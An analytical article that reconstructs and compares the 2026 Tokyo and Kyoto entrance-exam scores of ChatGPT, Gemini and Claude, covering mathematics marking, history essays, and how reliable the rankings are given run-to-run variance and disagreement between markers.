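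The miss is more likely to be in one of the two science mathematics papers, since they cover more advanced material. Nagase's *2026年東大二次試験、最新AIが理三合格レベルを突破、9割に迫る* (2026), the company's press release about its own test of the Tokyo exam, gives this a little support. It reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 all got full marks in humanities mathematics, but doesn't say whether any did so in the science paper, which was harder. However, that was a newer Gemini, and the release doesn't cover Kyoto's papers.

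If the missing paper was Tokyo's science mathematics, the loss can't have been very large. Gemini scored an estimated 396 out of 440 in February, so it lost about 44 marks across Japanese, mathematics, two sciences and English. Even if it had lost them all in mathematics, it would have scored about 76 out of 120 there, and it almost certainly lost some in other subjects.

By the same arithmetic, Gemini must have scored at least about 76 of the 120 marks in physics and chemistry, or 63 per cent, and it probably scored a good deal more. On this estimate, it finished within a mark or so of ChatGPT in February, so if it lost marks to ChatGPT in mathematics, it must have made them up in another subject.

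The only mark reported for Claude in these subjects is a perfect score in physics at the University of Tokyo. The English text of The Asia Business Daily has "Department of Physics", but this can only mean the physics paper, because applicants to Tokyo enter one of six broad categories and sit no exam for a department.

Claude's full mark on Tokyo's physics paper is impressive because the paper consists of a few long problems whose later parts tend to build on earlier ones, so a wrong sign near the start can make every later answer wrong. Claude was the only one of the three models with a reported full mark on this paper, but its lead over ChatGPT was small. Tokyo physics isn't among ChatGPT's five perfect papers, but ChatGPT scored above 90 per cent on it, which means it lost fewer than six marks.

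Claude's total suggests that it did less well in mathematics and chemistry than in physics, where it got full marks. It probably finished below the top applicant's 453 out of 550 in the science stream, which means that it lost at least 97 marks, none of them in physics. If its Common Test result was about as good as Gemini's, it lost nine or ten marks there, and if it did about as well as ChatGPT in Japanese and English, it lost at most 43 in those subjects. Claude would then have lost 45 or more of the 180 marks for mathematics and chemistry. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, so this is only a hint about where Claude was weaker, not an estimate of its marks.

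The models probably took biology too. The Asia Business Daily counts 11 papers at each university. Two Japanese papers, two mathematics papers, English, two histories, geography, physics and chemistry make ten, and biology would be the eleventh. But the coverage doesn't include a biology mark for any model.

The closest available evidence is indirect and covers only ChatGPT. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 92.4 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI gives a single score for all three sciences, and the questions don't require a written explanation.

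### How a written mathematics answer earns marks

A correct answer alone can earn very few marks, as a question from Kyoto's 2016 science mathematics paper shows. It asks for every prime number of the form p^q + q^p, where p and q are also prime. Trying a few small numbers gives the answer, 17 (2³ + 3² = 8 + 9), but nearly all the work is in proving that there are no others.

The proof is short. The marks below are illustrative and assume that the question is worth 20 marks, about the same as a question on Tokyo's science paper. They do not come from Kyoto's or Kawaijuku's marking scheme.

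| Step | Marks |
|---|---|
| If p and q are both odd, p^q + q^p is even and greater than 2, so it isn't prime | 4 |
| At least one of them must therefore be 2; if both are 2, the sum is 8, which isn't prime | 2 |
| With 2 and 3, the sum is 17, which is prime | 3 |
| A prime q greater than 3 isn't a multiple of 3, so q² leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3 | 4 |
| Since q is odd, 2^q leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3 | 4 |
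| So 2^q + q² is a multiple of 3 and greater than 3, which means that it is never prime, and 17 is the only answer | 3 |

A candidate who writes only "17" and the sum that produces it has the right answer but gets three marks. Another who deals with the odd primes properly, but then only tries q = 5, 7, 11 and 13, gets about nine. The sums are 57, 177, 2,169 and 8,361, all multiples of 3. The pattern does continue, but four examples can't prove that for infinitely many primes. A third candidate who gives the whole proof but adds 8 and 9 to make 19 still gets about 17 marks, despite the wrong final answer.

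An AI model could easily make the second candidate's mistake. A model that can run code could quickly check thousands of primes and confidently report that 17 is the only solution. The answer would be correct, but a marker would still deduct the marks for the last three steps.

Markers also have to decide how much detail to require. In the fifth step, a strict marker might want to see why 2^q leaves a remainder of 2 (the powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on), while a lenient one might accept the bare statement. This could make a difference of a mark or two on each of the paper's six questions. Full marks mean that Kawaijuku's teachers found no gap they thought worth a deduction.

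One question in the 2026 Tokyo exam asked candidates to draw a region on the plane. Nagase found that Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right formulas but couldn't draw the figure. The question was presumably on the science paper, because the same model got full marks on the humanities one. ChatGPT's perfect score in LifePrompt's test therefore raises the same issue as its Kyoto chemistry result. It may have drawn the region, perhaps by running plotting code, or the teachers may have accepted a description.

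### ChatGPT's rise from 38 marks to 120

ChatGPT scored 38 out of 120 on Tokyo's mathematics paper for science applicants in LifePrompt's 2025 test and 120 in 2026, according to Asia News Network. The paper has six questions, so 38 marks is less than two complete solutions would earn.

The 82-mark gain in mathematics more than accounts for the model's 50-point lead over the best human applicant in the science stream. If it had scored 38 in mathematics again and done equally well on everything else, its combined total would have been about 421, some 75 points above the passing score for Natural Sciences III but 32 below the top applicant.

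In 2025, ChatGPT got fewer than half of the questions right, and poor writing was at least part of the reason. The Asia Business Daily blames mistakes in the written explanations and a lack of elaboration. That January, ChatGPT had scored 91 per cent on the multiple-choice Common Test subjects for Humanities I. Those questions are easier, which explains part of the gap, but a model that often reaches the right answer and skips the steps would produce roughly this pattern.

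The teachers who noticed better-written arguments in 2026 singled out ChatGPT's answers to Tokyo's mathematics exam for science applicants. They called the reasoning extremely sophisticated and said the answers were far closer to model answers than the year before. Cram schools publish model answers for students to learn from, so the comparison covers layout and choice of method as well as the result. Nagase's release also says that models now write out their reasoning. The coverage has no similar comments on Gemini's or Claude's mathematics.

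It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was in mathematical ability and how much in presentation. LifePrompt tested o1 in 2025 and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 2026, each on new questions. The 2026 problems had a reputation for difficulty, so an easier paper doesn't explain the rise. Different instructions might explain some of it, since a prompt to justify every step could have recovered marks that the 2025 answers lost for brevity. But a prompt alone is unlikely to raise a score from under a third of the marks to full marks on a hard paper, so GPT-5.2 Thinking was very probably much better at the mathematics too.

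The coverage of LifePrompt's 2024 and 2025 Tokyo rounds gives results only for OpenAI's models, so there is no comparable earlier mark for Gemini or Claude. Even ChatGPT has no mathematics mark from 2024 in that coverage. Gemini's only reported earlier result is from the multiple-choice Common Test in January 2026. Gemini's three perfect papers may therefore reflect as steep an improvement as ChatGPT's, or Gemini may already have been good at written mathematics in 2025.

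Future rounds of the test will be less useful for comparing models in mathematics, because a model can't improve on full marks. ChatGPT got full marks on four papers and Gemini on three, so these scores barely help to rank the two, although the models could still differ on harder problems. OpenAI reports that at its release GPT-5.2 Thinking, using Python code, solved only 40.3 per cent of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level mathematics problems.

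Claude's mathematics is the largest gap in these results, and tests of later versions only partly fill it. Claude Opus 4.6 got full marks on Tokyo's humanities mathematics paper in Nagase's test. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 46 mathematics questions correctly in Jung's South Korean newspaper test. By the model's own estimate, it needed less than five minutes for the mathematics and English questions together. However, the Korean exam requires only final answers, so a candidate who found 17 by trial and error would get full credit.

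## History, Japanese and English

The three models' marks differed much more in history than in mathematics. ChatGPT got 25 per cent on Tokyo's world history paper and Gemini got 80. In Japanese history, Gemini got 70 per cent and Claude had the highest mark of the three. These figures come from The Asia Business Daily, which also reports that ChatGPT struggled with Tokyo's Japanese paper. Japan Forward reports that ChatGPT scored around 90 per cent in English.

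| Paper | Marks available | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo world history | 60 | 25% (15) | 80% (48) | not reported |
| Tokyo Japanese history | 60 | not reported | 70% (42) | highest of the three, no figure |
| Tokyo geography | 60 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Tokyo Japanese | humanities 120, science 80 | weak, no figure | not reported | not reported |
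| Tokyo English | 120 | about 90% (108) | not reported | not reported |
| Kyoto history, geography, Japanese and English | varies by faculty | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The numbers in brackets are the percentages converted into marks. Claude must have scored at least 42 marks in Japanese history, since Gemini scored 42 and Claude's mark was the highest.

### What the history papers ask for

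Tokyo's world history paper traditionally opens with a long essay of several hundred characters. The question sets a broad theme, often spanning several regions and centuries, and lists terms the candidate must use. Shorter essays and brief factual questions follow.

The long essay tests whether candidates can use facts to build an explanation. Suppose they have to explain how silver connected the economies of the Americas and China in the sixteenth century, using the terms "Potosí", "Manila" and "single-whip reform". One candidate writes that Potosí was a rich silver mine in the Andes, that Spain made Manila its colonial capital in 1571, and that the single-whip reform simplified taxes in Ming China. These statements are all true, but they don't explain how silver connected the two economies.

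Another candidate uses each of the same three terms to explain the silver trade. The candidate writes that the single-whip reform made people pay taxes in silver, which raised demand for it in China. Silver therefore bought more goods there than in Europe, so Spanish merchants shipped it from mines such as Potosí across the Pacific to Manila and traded it for Chinese silk.

A hypothetical marking scheme could give one mark for each of the three terms used correctly and three marks for each of the three links (tax reform to demand, demand to price, price to trade). The second candidate would get all 12 marks and the first would get three, or 25 per cent. Kawaijuku's real scheme isn't public, but the example shows how a well-informed answer can get a very low mark.

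The Japanese history paper relies more on source passages. According to Nagase, candidates have to read the sources, write about the period and put the content into the historical terms the examiner wants. For example, a passage about villagers who jointly promise to deliver their lord's taxes should lead a candidate to the term *jige-uke*, the collective tax contract of a self-governing medieval village. Nagase's own test found that AI models tended only to summarise the passages, which does not show any knowledge of history.

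Candidates also have very little space. Some questions set no character limit, so Nagase calculated one by allowing 30 characters for each line on the answer sheet. A five-line answer has room for 150 characters, which is two or three sentences of Japanese.

### Why ChatGPT lost marks in world history

The Asia Business Daily, in English, gives the assessment of ChatGPT's world history answers as "knowledge but weak logical connections". ChatGPT's essays were apparently more like the list of facts about silver than the explanation.

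The same group of teachers praised ChatGPT's reasoning in mathematics, but a history essay calls for a different kind of reasoning. In a proof, the writer can check whether each step follows from the previous one. A history essay could include dozens of facts, and the writer has to judge which events caused which and what to leave out.

ChatGPT also lost marks for answers that exceeded the length limit. Human candidates can hardly make this mistake, since they write in a space with a fixed number of lines. Language models process text in chunks that can contain several characters, so they don't automatically keep count of the characters they write. A limit given in lines is even harder to follow if the model is given only the question paper. Nagase solved this by giving the limit in characters, but the coverage doesn't say whether LifePrompt did the same.

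It also doesn't say how many marks ChatGPT lost for writing overlong answers. If the teachers took off a mark or two, the low score mostly reflects the quality of the argument. If they refused to mark an overlong essay, ChatGPT could have lost a large share of the marks for a reason that has little to do with history.

The coverage includes no comments from the teachers on Gemini's or Claude's essays. Gemini may have argued better than ChatGPT, kept to the limits better, or both. Academic Jobs' *ChatGPT Outperforms Humans on UTokyo Entrance Exams* describes AI-written Japanese as grammatical but sometimes lacking the rhetorical flair that graders value. However, it quotes no grader, and its suggestion that ChatGPT had trouble with chronology is hard to reconcile with the finding that ChatGPT knew the facts.

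### Estimating the missing Japanese and English marks

ChatGPT's totals suggest a weak Japanese score of roughly 64 to 74 per cent. It earned an estimated 397 of the 440 February marks in Tokyo's science stream, including 120 in mathematics and about 108 in English. If it scored above 90 per cent but below full marks in both physics and chemistry, those two subjects account for another 110 to 118 marks, which leaves 51 to 59 out of 80 for Japanese.

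Kyoto's medical course gives a similar result. ChatGPT's combined total there was 1,176. A Common Test result of 97 per cent would account for about 267 of those points, leaving 909. Mathematics and chemistry account for 400 of these, physics for between 136 and 149, and English for 270 if ChatGPT did as well in English at Kyoto as at Tokyo. That leaves between 90 and 103 out of 150 for Japanese, or 60 to 69 per cent.

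ChatGPT probably got about two-thirds of the marks in Japanese at both universities, down from 90 per cent in January. The February papers are harder as well as mostly written, so its writing can't be the only reason for the drop. Two-thirds is a respectable mark at this level, since a borderline applicant to Humanities I needed only about 55 per cent of the second-stage marks in 2025.

For Gemini, the same method gives only a minimum language mark. Gemini had an estimated 396 February marks in the science stream, so even with all 240 marks in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it would have needed 156 of the 200 marks for Japanese and English. ChatGPT had between 159 and 167 on those two papers. Gemini was therefore at most about 11 marks behind ChatGPT on them, and it was ahead if it lost more than that in mathematics and science. Claude's totals are unreported, so its language marks can't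 be estimated this way.

### How the optional papers affect the humanities ranking

World history is worth 60 marks, so ChatGPT's score of 25 per cent is 15 marks and Gemini's 80 per cent is 48. The 33-mark gap is almost twice ChatGPT's 18-mark lead over the best admitted humanities applicant.

It is also much larger than ChatGPT's lead of about six points from the Common Test. If world history counted for both models, Gemini would have been 27 points ahead after the Common Test and world history. ChatGPT could then have outscored it by 26 points across Japanese, English, mathematics and the other optional paper and still finished behind.

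Academic Jobs is the only outlet found to give Gemini's humanities total, which it puts at 460. It cites no source and says Gemini lagged, although it gives ChatGPT's total as 452. Gemini's total is at least consistent with The Asia Business Daily, which has Gemini ahead. If the total is right, and world history counted for both models, ChatGPT trailed by 27 points in world history and made up 19 of them on other papers. With Gemini's world history mark, ChatGPT would have won comfortably.

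But world history may not have counted towards ChatGPT's total. ChatGPT scored about 345 February marks in the humanities stream. Subtracting 80 for mathematics and 108 for English leaves 157 for Japanese and the two optional papers. If its score rate in Japanese was the same as in the science stream, it scored between 77 and 89 marks in Japanese and between 68 and 80 on the two optional papers together.

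If 15 of those marks came from world history, ChatGPT must have scored at least 53 out of 60 on the other paper. That seems unlikely for Japanese history, because The Asia Business Daily reports that ChatGPT struggled with Tokyo's history subjects. It is possible for geography, though that was one of the AI models' weaker subjects in January. If the two papers were Japanese history and geography, ChatGPT would have averaged 34 to 40 marks on each, which is much more plausible.

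The numbers could also fit if the 25 per cent leaves out the short factual questions in world history, as it may, since Kyodo News applies it to "essay-style questions". If the essays carried 45 of the 60 marks, ChatGPT would have scored about 11 on them and up to 15 on the factual questions. It would then have needed between 42 and 54 on the other paper, and could have trailed Gemini by as little as 22 marks in world history. The Asia Business Daily, however, gives 25 per cent as the score rate for the subject.

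The choice of papers could even reverse the ranking. The table below is based on three assumptions: ChatGPT gets 37 marks in both Japanese history and geography, the middle of the range above; Gemini also gets 37 in geography; and the two tie on every other February paper. The last column includes Gemini's six-point deficit from January.

| Optional papers counted | ChatGPT | Gemini | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
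| World history and Japanese history | 52 | 90 | Gemini ahead by 32 |
| World history and geography | 52 | 85 | Gemini ahead by 27 |
| Japanese history and geography | 74 | 79 | ChatGPT ahead by 1 |
| Each model's best pair | 74 | 90 | Gemini ahead by 10 |

If each model is scored on its best pair of subjects, Gemini's lead is close to the eight points that Academic Jobs' figure implies. This is only weak evidence that LifePrompt chose the pairs that way, because so much of the table is assumed. If LifePrompt did, the method helped ChatGPT. Human applicants can also avoid a bad subject, but they have to choose before they know their marks. An applicant who had prepared for world history and scored as ChatGPT did would have had to keep the low mark.

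### Were essays a general weakness?

Some coverage treats the 25 per cent score as a result for essays in general. Kyodo News refers to essay-style questions "in subjects like World History", but The Asia Business Daily gives that score only for world history. Academic Jobs goes further, citing history as one of the gaps that suggest the exams still test skills only humans have.

Gemini's and Claude's marks contradict this. Gemini got 80 per cent in world history and 70 in Japanese history, where Claude did at least as well. If the best admitted humanities applicant scored about 95 per cent on the Common Test, they got roughly 75 per cent of the February marks. Gemini also averaged 75 per cent over the two history papers. This compares two papers with a whole exam, but Gemini's essays were clearly good enough for a strong applicant.

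ChatGPT's result at Kyoto also makes 25 per cent look unusual. Its total for the Faculty of Law was 771, of which the Common Test would have supplied about 276. Subtracting those marks, 150 for mathematics and 180 for English leaves about 165 for Japanese and one history or geography paper. If its Japanese was as good as the estimate for the medical course, it scored between 62 and 75 out of 100 on whichever history or geography paper counted. LifePrompt may again have picked the best one. Still, to score only 25 on that paper, ChatGPT would have needed about 140 of the 150 marks in Japanese, which was one of its weaker subjects.

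### The Nikkei's explanation

According to The Asia Business Daily's summary, the Nikkei takes the differences as a sign that each model has its own strengths, which depend on its training data and characteristics. This may be true, but the marks are the only evidence for it in the coverage.

ChatGPT's low mark was probably not caused by a lack of history in its training data. According to the assessment, it had the knowledge, and it also did better than Gemini on the January test. The gap in world history therefore seems to come from how the models used what they knew.

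That could be a result of later training, in which developers reward a model for some kinds of answer over others. Gemini got full marks on three of the four mathematics papers and also did well in history, so a developer doesn't have to give up one for the other. OpenAI promoted GPT-5.2 for its science and mathematics, but that doesn't show that the company neglected essays.

The models may also do little planning before they write an essay, which could help explain poorly connected answers. In Nagase's test, they took one or two minutes on each history paper but up to 20 minutes on mathematics. Lack of planning can't explain why Gemini did so much better than ChatGPT unless Gemini planned more in LifePrompt's test, and nobody has published timings for that test.

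Chance is also a plausible explanation for the world history mark, which comes from a single paper dominated by one essay. A model that misread the theme or a required term on the scanned page could lose many of the marks, and might do far better on a second attempt. Claude's lead in Japanese history is just as hard to interpret, because its size is unknown and Claude has no reported mark on any other history paper.

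There is stronger evidence that ChatGPT has a lasting weakness in Japanese, which was its lowest-scoring subject in January and seems to have been among its weaker ones at both universities in February. Gemini and Claude have no reported marks in Japanese, so they may be equally weak in it.

LifePrompt could test the Nikkei's explanation by giving all three models ten years of Tokyo world history papers, several times each, with the length limits stated in characters. The models' training data probably included published answers to many of those papers, which would raise their marks. But if ChatGPT still fell far behind Gemini year after year, bad luck on one essay could not reasonably explain the gap.

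## How far the ranking of the three models can be trusted

In Nagase's test of the 2026 Tokyo exam, the science ranking was probably the exact reverse of LifePrompt's. Nagase gave the papers to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on the exam days, and Claude came first in both streams, Gemini second and GPT third.

All three models scored at least 80 per cent in both streams, and Claude had the highest total, at close to 90 per cent. These figures cover only the second-stage exam, where 80 per cent is 352 marks out of 440. The 2026 passing score for Natural Sciences III, the hardest category, was about 346, including Common Test points. All three models therefore had enough marks to pass without any Common Test points. Both tests show that models of this generation can pass, but a different model came first in each.

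### What Nagase found

Nagase's release gives a mark for only one subject, humanities mathematics, where all three models got full marks, so it's impossible to tell which exam papers put Claude ahead.

The weaknesses that Nagase describes don't help to explain the ranking either, because the release reports all of them for the models as a group, except Claude's failure on the drawing question in mathematics. The shared weaknesses include trouble with figures and a habit of summarising sources in Japanese history, where Nagase wonders whether the detail of the passages influenced the models too much.

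The company left out the Chinese model DeepSeek because its latest version dated from December 2025 and it had scored poorly in a preliminary trial that year. But the company included GPT-5.2, which was just as old, so the poor scores were probably the real reason. Nagase develops its own AI teaching materials and says it doesn't want to depend on a single model, so it has no obvious motive to favour Anthropic.

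### Why the two orders might differ

The two tests differed in almost every respect except the exam itself.

| | LifePrompt | Nagase |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Google's model | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| OpenAI's model | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2, mode not given |
| Form of the questions | images of the pages | text, with figures and tables as images |
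| Length limits | not reported | 30 characters a line where the question set no limit |
| Marking | Kawaijuku's teachers | Toshin's own scheme, with part marks |
| Score | combined total out of 550 | percentage of second-stage marks |
| Science order | ChatGPT, Gemini, probably Claude | Claude, Gemini, GPT |
| Humanities order | Gemini ahead of ChatGPT, Claude's place unknown | Claude, Gemini, GPT |

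The newer version, Claude Opus 4.6, is the most likely reason for Claude's rise from third place to first. Claude Opus 4.5 probably scored below 453 in LifePrompt's science total. Without the roughly 100 points for the Common Test, that is at most about 353 on the February papers, or 80 per cent. If Nagase's figure of nearly 90 per cent applies to science, Opus 4.6 scored at least 30 points more, easily enough to account for the change in rank.

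GPT-5.2 is a rough control, because both companies tested it. It scored an estimated 397 February marks in LifePrompt's science stream. In Nagase's test it finished behind Claude, which scored below 90 per cent (396 marks), so GPT-5.2's score must have been lower than in LifePrompt's test. Gemini scored an estimated 396 in LifePrompt's test and less than that in Nagase's, even though Nagase tested a newer version. Nagase's conditions evidently didn't raise every model's marks, so Claude's improvement needs an explanation specific to Claude.

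The new version is one possible explanation, but a change in conditions could also have helped Claude more than the others. Neither company gave Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 the same exam papers under the same conditions, which would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

There is good evidence that models' scores depend on whether they receive the questions as text or as images. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (Pyeon, Heo and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on the 46 mathematics questions in South Korea's national entrance exam. Each question was supplied as text, as an image of the whole question, or as text with the figure attached, but models that read only text received only the first format. Models consistently did better with text than with images, even though the text-only version left out the diagrams that accompanied eight of the questions.

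LifePrompt's method resembles the image format, and Nagase's resembles text with figures. Switching from images to text could reverse a close ranking if one model reads scanned pages less well than another. ChatGPT already had full marks in mathematics from images, so text couldn't raise its score there, but it may have raised Claude's and Gemini's, which would be consistent with the change in ranking. However, the versions of Claude and Gemini also changed between the two tests, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the input format and how much from the new versions.

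Pyeon and colleagues also found that GPT-5's score rose from 82.6 to 100 out of 100 as they increased its reasoning effort, a setting that neither Japanese company reported. The increase used four to five times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes). If Nagase ran GPT-5.2 at a lower setting than LifePrompt did, that alone could have put that model last.

Nagase's character limits probably mattered most in the humanities stream, where ChatGPT had lost marks for writing too much in LifePrompt's test. They can't explain much of the change in science, where only the Japanese paper, worth 80 marks, requires long prose answers in Japanese.

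GPT-5.2 did better in Nagase's humanities stream than in LifePrompt's, scoring at least 352 marks compared with an estimated 345. It also seems unlikely to have repeated its 25 per cent in world history. It lost at most 88 marks in total, and 25 per cent in world history would account for 45 of them. If it again lost 12 marks in English, it would have needed 149 of the 180 marks in Japanese and Japanese history, or 83 per cent, even though Nagase singled out Japanese history as a weakness.

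This assumes that Nagase counted the two history papers, the only optional humanities papers it mentions. If it did, GPT-5.2 either wrote much better world history essays for Nagase or had much more lenient markers. Clear length limits, text input or simply a second attempt may have helped. Either way, the 25 per cent looks more like the result of one run than a sign of a fixed weakness in history.

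Toshin's subject staff wrote reference answers, divided up the marks and set the criteria on the day of the exam. Kawaijuku's teachers worked separately, and the two groups could reasonably have valued the same answer differently.

On the drawing question, for example, one scheme might give five of the 20 marks for the drawing, while the other accepts a precise description of the region. A model that can't draw would score five marks lower under the first scheme. Two differences of that size would add up to more than a seven-point lead. Nobody has published the same answers marked under both schemes, so it's impossible to isolate this effect.

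The Common Test's effect on the combined totals is the only effect that can be separated from the rest, because it can be calculated. Without the Common Test, the seven-point lead in science that The Asia Business Daily reports for ChatGPT over Gemini shrinks to an estimated one mark. The two models were practically level in one test and Gemini was ahead by an unknown margin in the other, so Nagase's science result for GPT and Gemini hardly contradicts LifePrompt's.

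In the humanities stream, Gemini finished ahead of ChatGPT despite a lower Common Test score. A different version of Gemini also finished ahead in Nagase's test, which used different input and different markers. This is the only comparison between two companies' models on which both tests are known to agree.

### Would the same models finish in the same order again?

Seven points out of 550 is 1.3 per cent. Even if LifePrompt repeated its test with nothing changed, a lead that small could disappear.

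A language model writes its answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness. A small difference near the start can lead to a different method and a different answer. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most commercial services don't let users keep these random choices the same from run to run. That study ran models 30 times on the same task, and their scores overlapped so much that a single run of each could rank them in the wrong order.

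*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle physics software, shows how much scores can vary between repeated runs. Researchers ran ten models through the whole test five times with the same prompts and settings. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically stray from their average, was about 1.3 points out of 100, and 2.8 for the least stable model. The researchers concluded that their results couldn't support rankings between models only one or two passes apart.

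If marks on the Tokyo exam varied by the same percentage, a model's second-stage total would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 marks. The gap between two models varies more than either total, because both can move:

standard deviation of the gap = √(5.5² + 5.5²) ≈ 7.8 marks

Two equally good models would then finish seven or more marks apart in over a third of repeats. If ChatGPT really were one mark better than Gemini on the February science papers, Gemini would still outscore it in about 45 per cent of repeats.

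These are illustrations, because the software test differs from an entrance exam. The ten models in that test scored between 60 and 81 per cent, and scores around 90 have less room to vary. But on an exam with a few long questions, one mistake can lose a model many marks.

Scores on some tests vary much less between runs. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which used questions about a method of managing software projects, also ran every model five times. The standard deviations were between 0.1 and 0.6 points out of 100, and the ranking stayed the same. But even with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the gap between two models on the Tokyo papers would typically move by three or four marks, so a one-mark lead would still mean very little.

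The perfect mathematics papers are also weaker evidence for a ranking than they appear. The four papers contain about 20 questions in total. If two equally good models each had a 97 per cent chance of getting full marks on any one question, each would have a 54 per cent chance of getting full marks on all 20 (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). In about half of all tests, exactly one of the two would have a perfect record. The difference between ChatGPT's four perfect papers and Gemini's three could easily be due to chance.

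ChatGPT's lead on the Common Test is more convincing. It is 5.5 points out of 100, about three times the typical gap between two equal models if scores vary as they did in *HEPToolBench 1.2*. ChatGPT was therefore probably better at this test, so its small lead in the combined science total may be real. There is no comparable evidence that it was better at the written science papers.

With this much variation, about five runs of each model would be enough to confirm a true seven-mark lead. Confirming a one-mark lead would take about 250 runs of each, and teachers would have to mark all of them.

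### How much markers disagree

Repeated runs wouldn't remove the uncertainty in the marking. For *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) collected 32,534 student answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that British pupils take at about 16. Two qualified examiners marked each answer independently.

The researchers measured the examiners' agreement on a scale where 1 means identical marks and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The measure squares each difference, so a four-mark disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-mark disagreement. Agreement was 0.84 in mathematics, 0.69 in the sciences and 0.65 in English. The English figure is the least certain because it comes from only eight questions.

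All three researchers work for Medly AI, a tutoring company, and the study compares AI markers with human ones. Low agreement between the human examiners makes the AI markers look better, so independent evidence on how often human markers agree is useful. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) provides some for physics. Three people from Durham University marked 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions, most worth only one or two marks. Even with the correct solutions in front of them, all three gave the same mark on only 77 per cent of the answers.

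These studies suggest that LifePrompt's mathematics marks are the most reliable and that the science marks may be less reliable than one would expect. Ranking AI models is probably harder than the studies suggest. GCSE answers range from very weak to excellent, and examiners can easily tell the extremes apart, but three strong models are likely to write answers of more similar quality.

Markers can also judge the general standard correctly but rank the essays in the wrong order. Yeadon and colleagues illustrate this with five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 marks. A marker who gives the same five marks in reverse order gets the average and the spread right, but ranks the best essay last. Kawaijuku's teachers could therefore be right that all three models wrote like strong applicants, even if their marks don't reliably show which wrote best.

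The humanities stream is the most exposed to this problem. Japanese and the two optional papers carry 240 of its 440 marks, so marking one model 3 per cent more generously on them would add about seven marks to its score. That is roughly Gemini's smallest possible lead over ChatGPT in February. Claude's first place in Japanese history could also depend on a single judgement, because it may have led Gemini by only a mark or two.

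Ordinary disagreement between competent markers is very unlikely, however, to explain ChatGPT's 33-mark deficit in world history.

Scores are more reliable when several people mark each answer. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers marked the same 30 Korean essays, some by students and some by AI models. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, the marks for organisation had a reliability of 0.62 with a single reader and 0.83 when all three readers' marks were averaged. Reliability for the naturalness of the Korean stayed low even after averaging. The coverage of LifePrompt's test doesn't mention how many teachers marked each answer, or whether a second teacher checked the essays.

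### The models have since changed

Newer versions have replaced all three models LifePrompt tested. By June 2026, Fox and colleagues were using GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as markers. The 2026 ranking is therefore a poor guide to which company's current model would do best on the next Tokyo exam, especially as Claude seems to have improved so much from one version to the next.

In Jung's South Korean newspaper test in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 questions correctly, which shows how much the newer models have improved. The prompt simply asked for the answers, and Jung set the model's effort level to "High".

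By Claude's account, the mathematical formulas in the PDF came through as garbled text, so it converted the pages into images and worked from those. It also ran Python code to check two probability questions with many possible combinations. Text evidently helps only when the transcription is good, and a model that can choose its own input and tools may depend less on how a tester prepares the papers.

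Only two of the free ChatGPT model's 14 misses in mathematics were wrong answers. It marked the other 12 as unconfirmed. Perplexity left two questions blank because it couldn't recover a chart and a graph from the PDFs.

Claude's perfect score also shows how quickly such a test can stop distinguishing the best models. When Pyeon and colleagues tested the previous year's mathematics questions in November 2025, only models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family got full marks, and only with some combinations of input format and prompt language.
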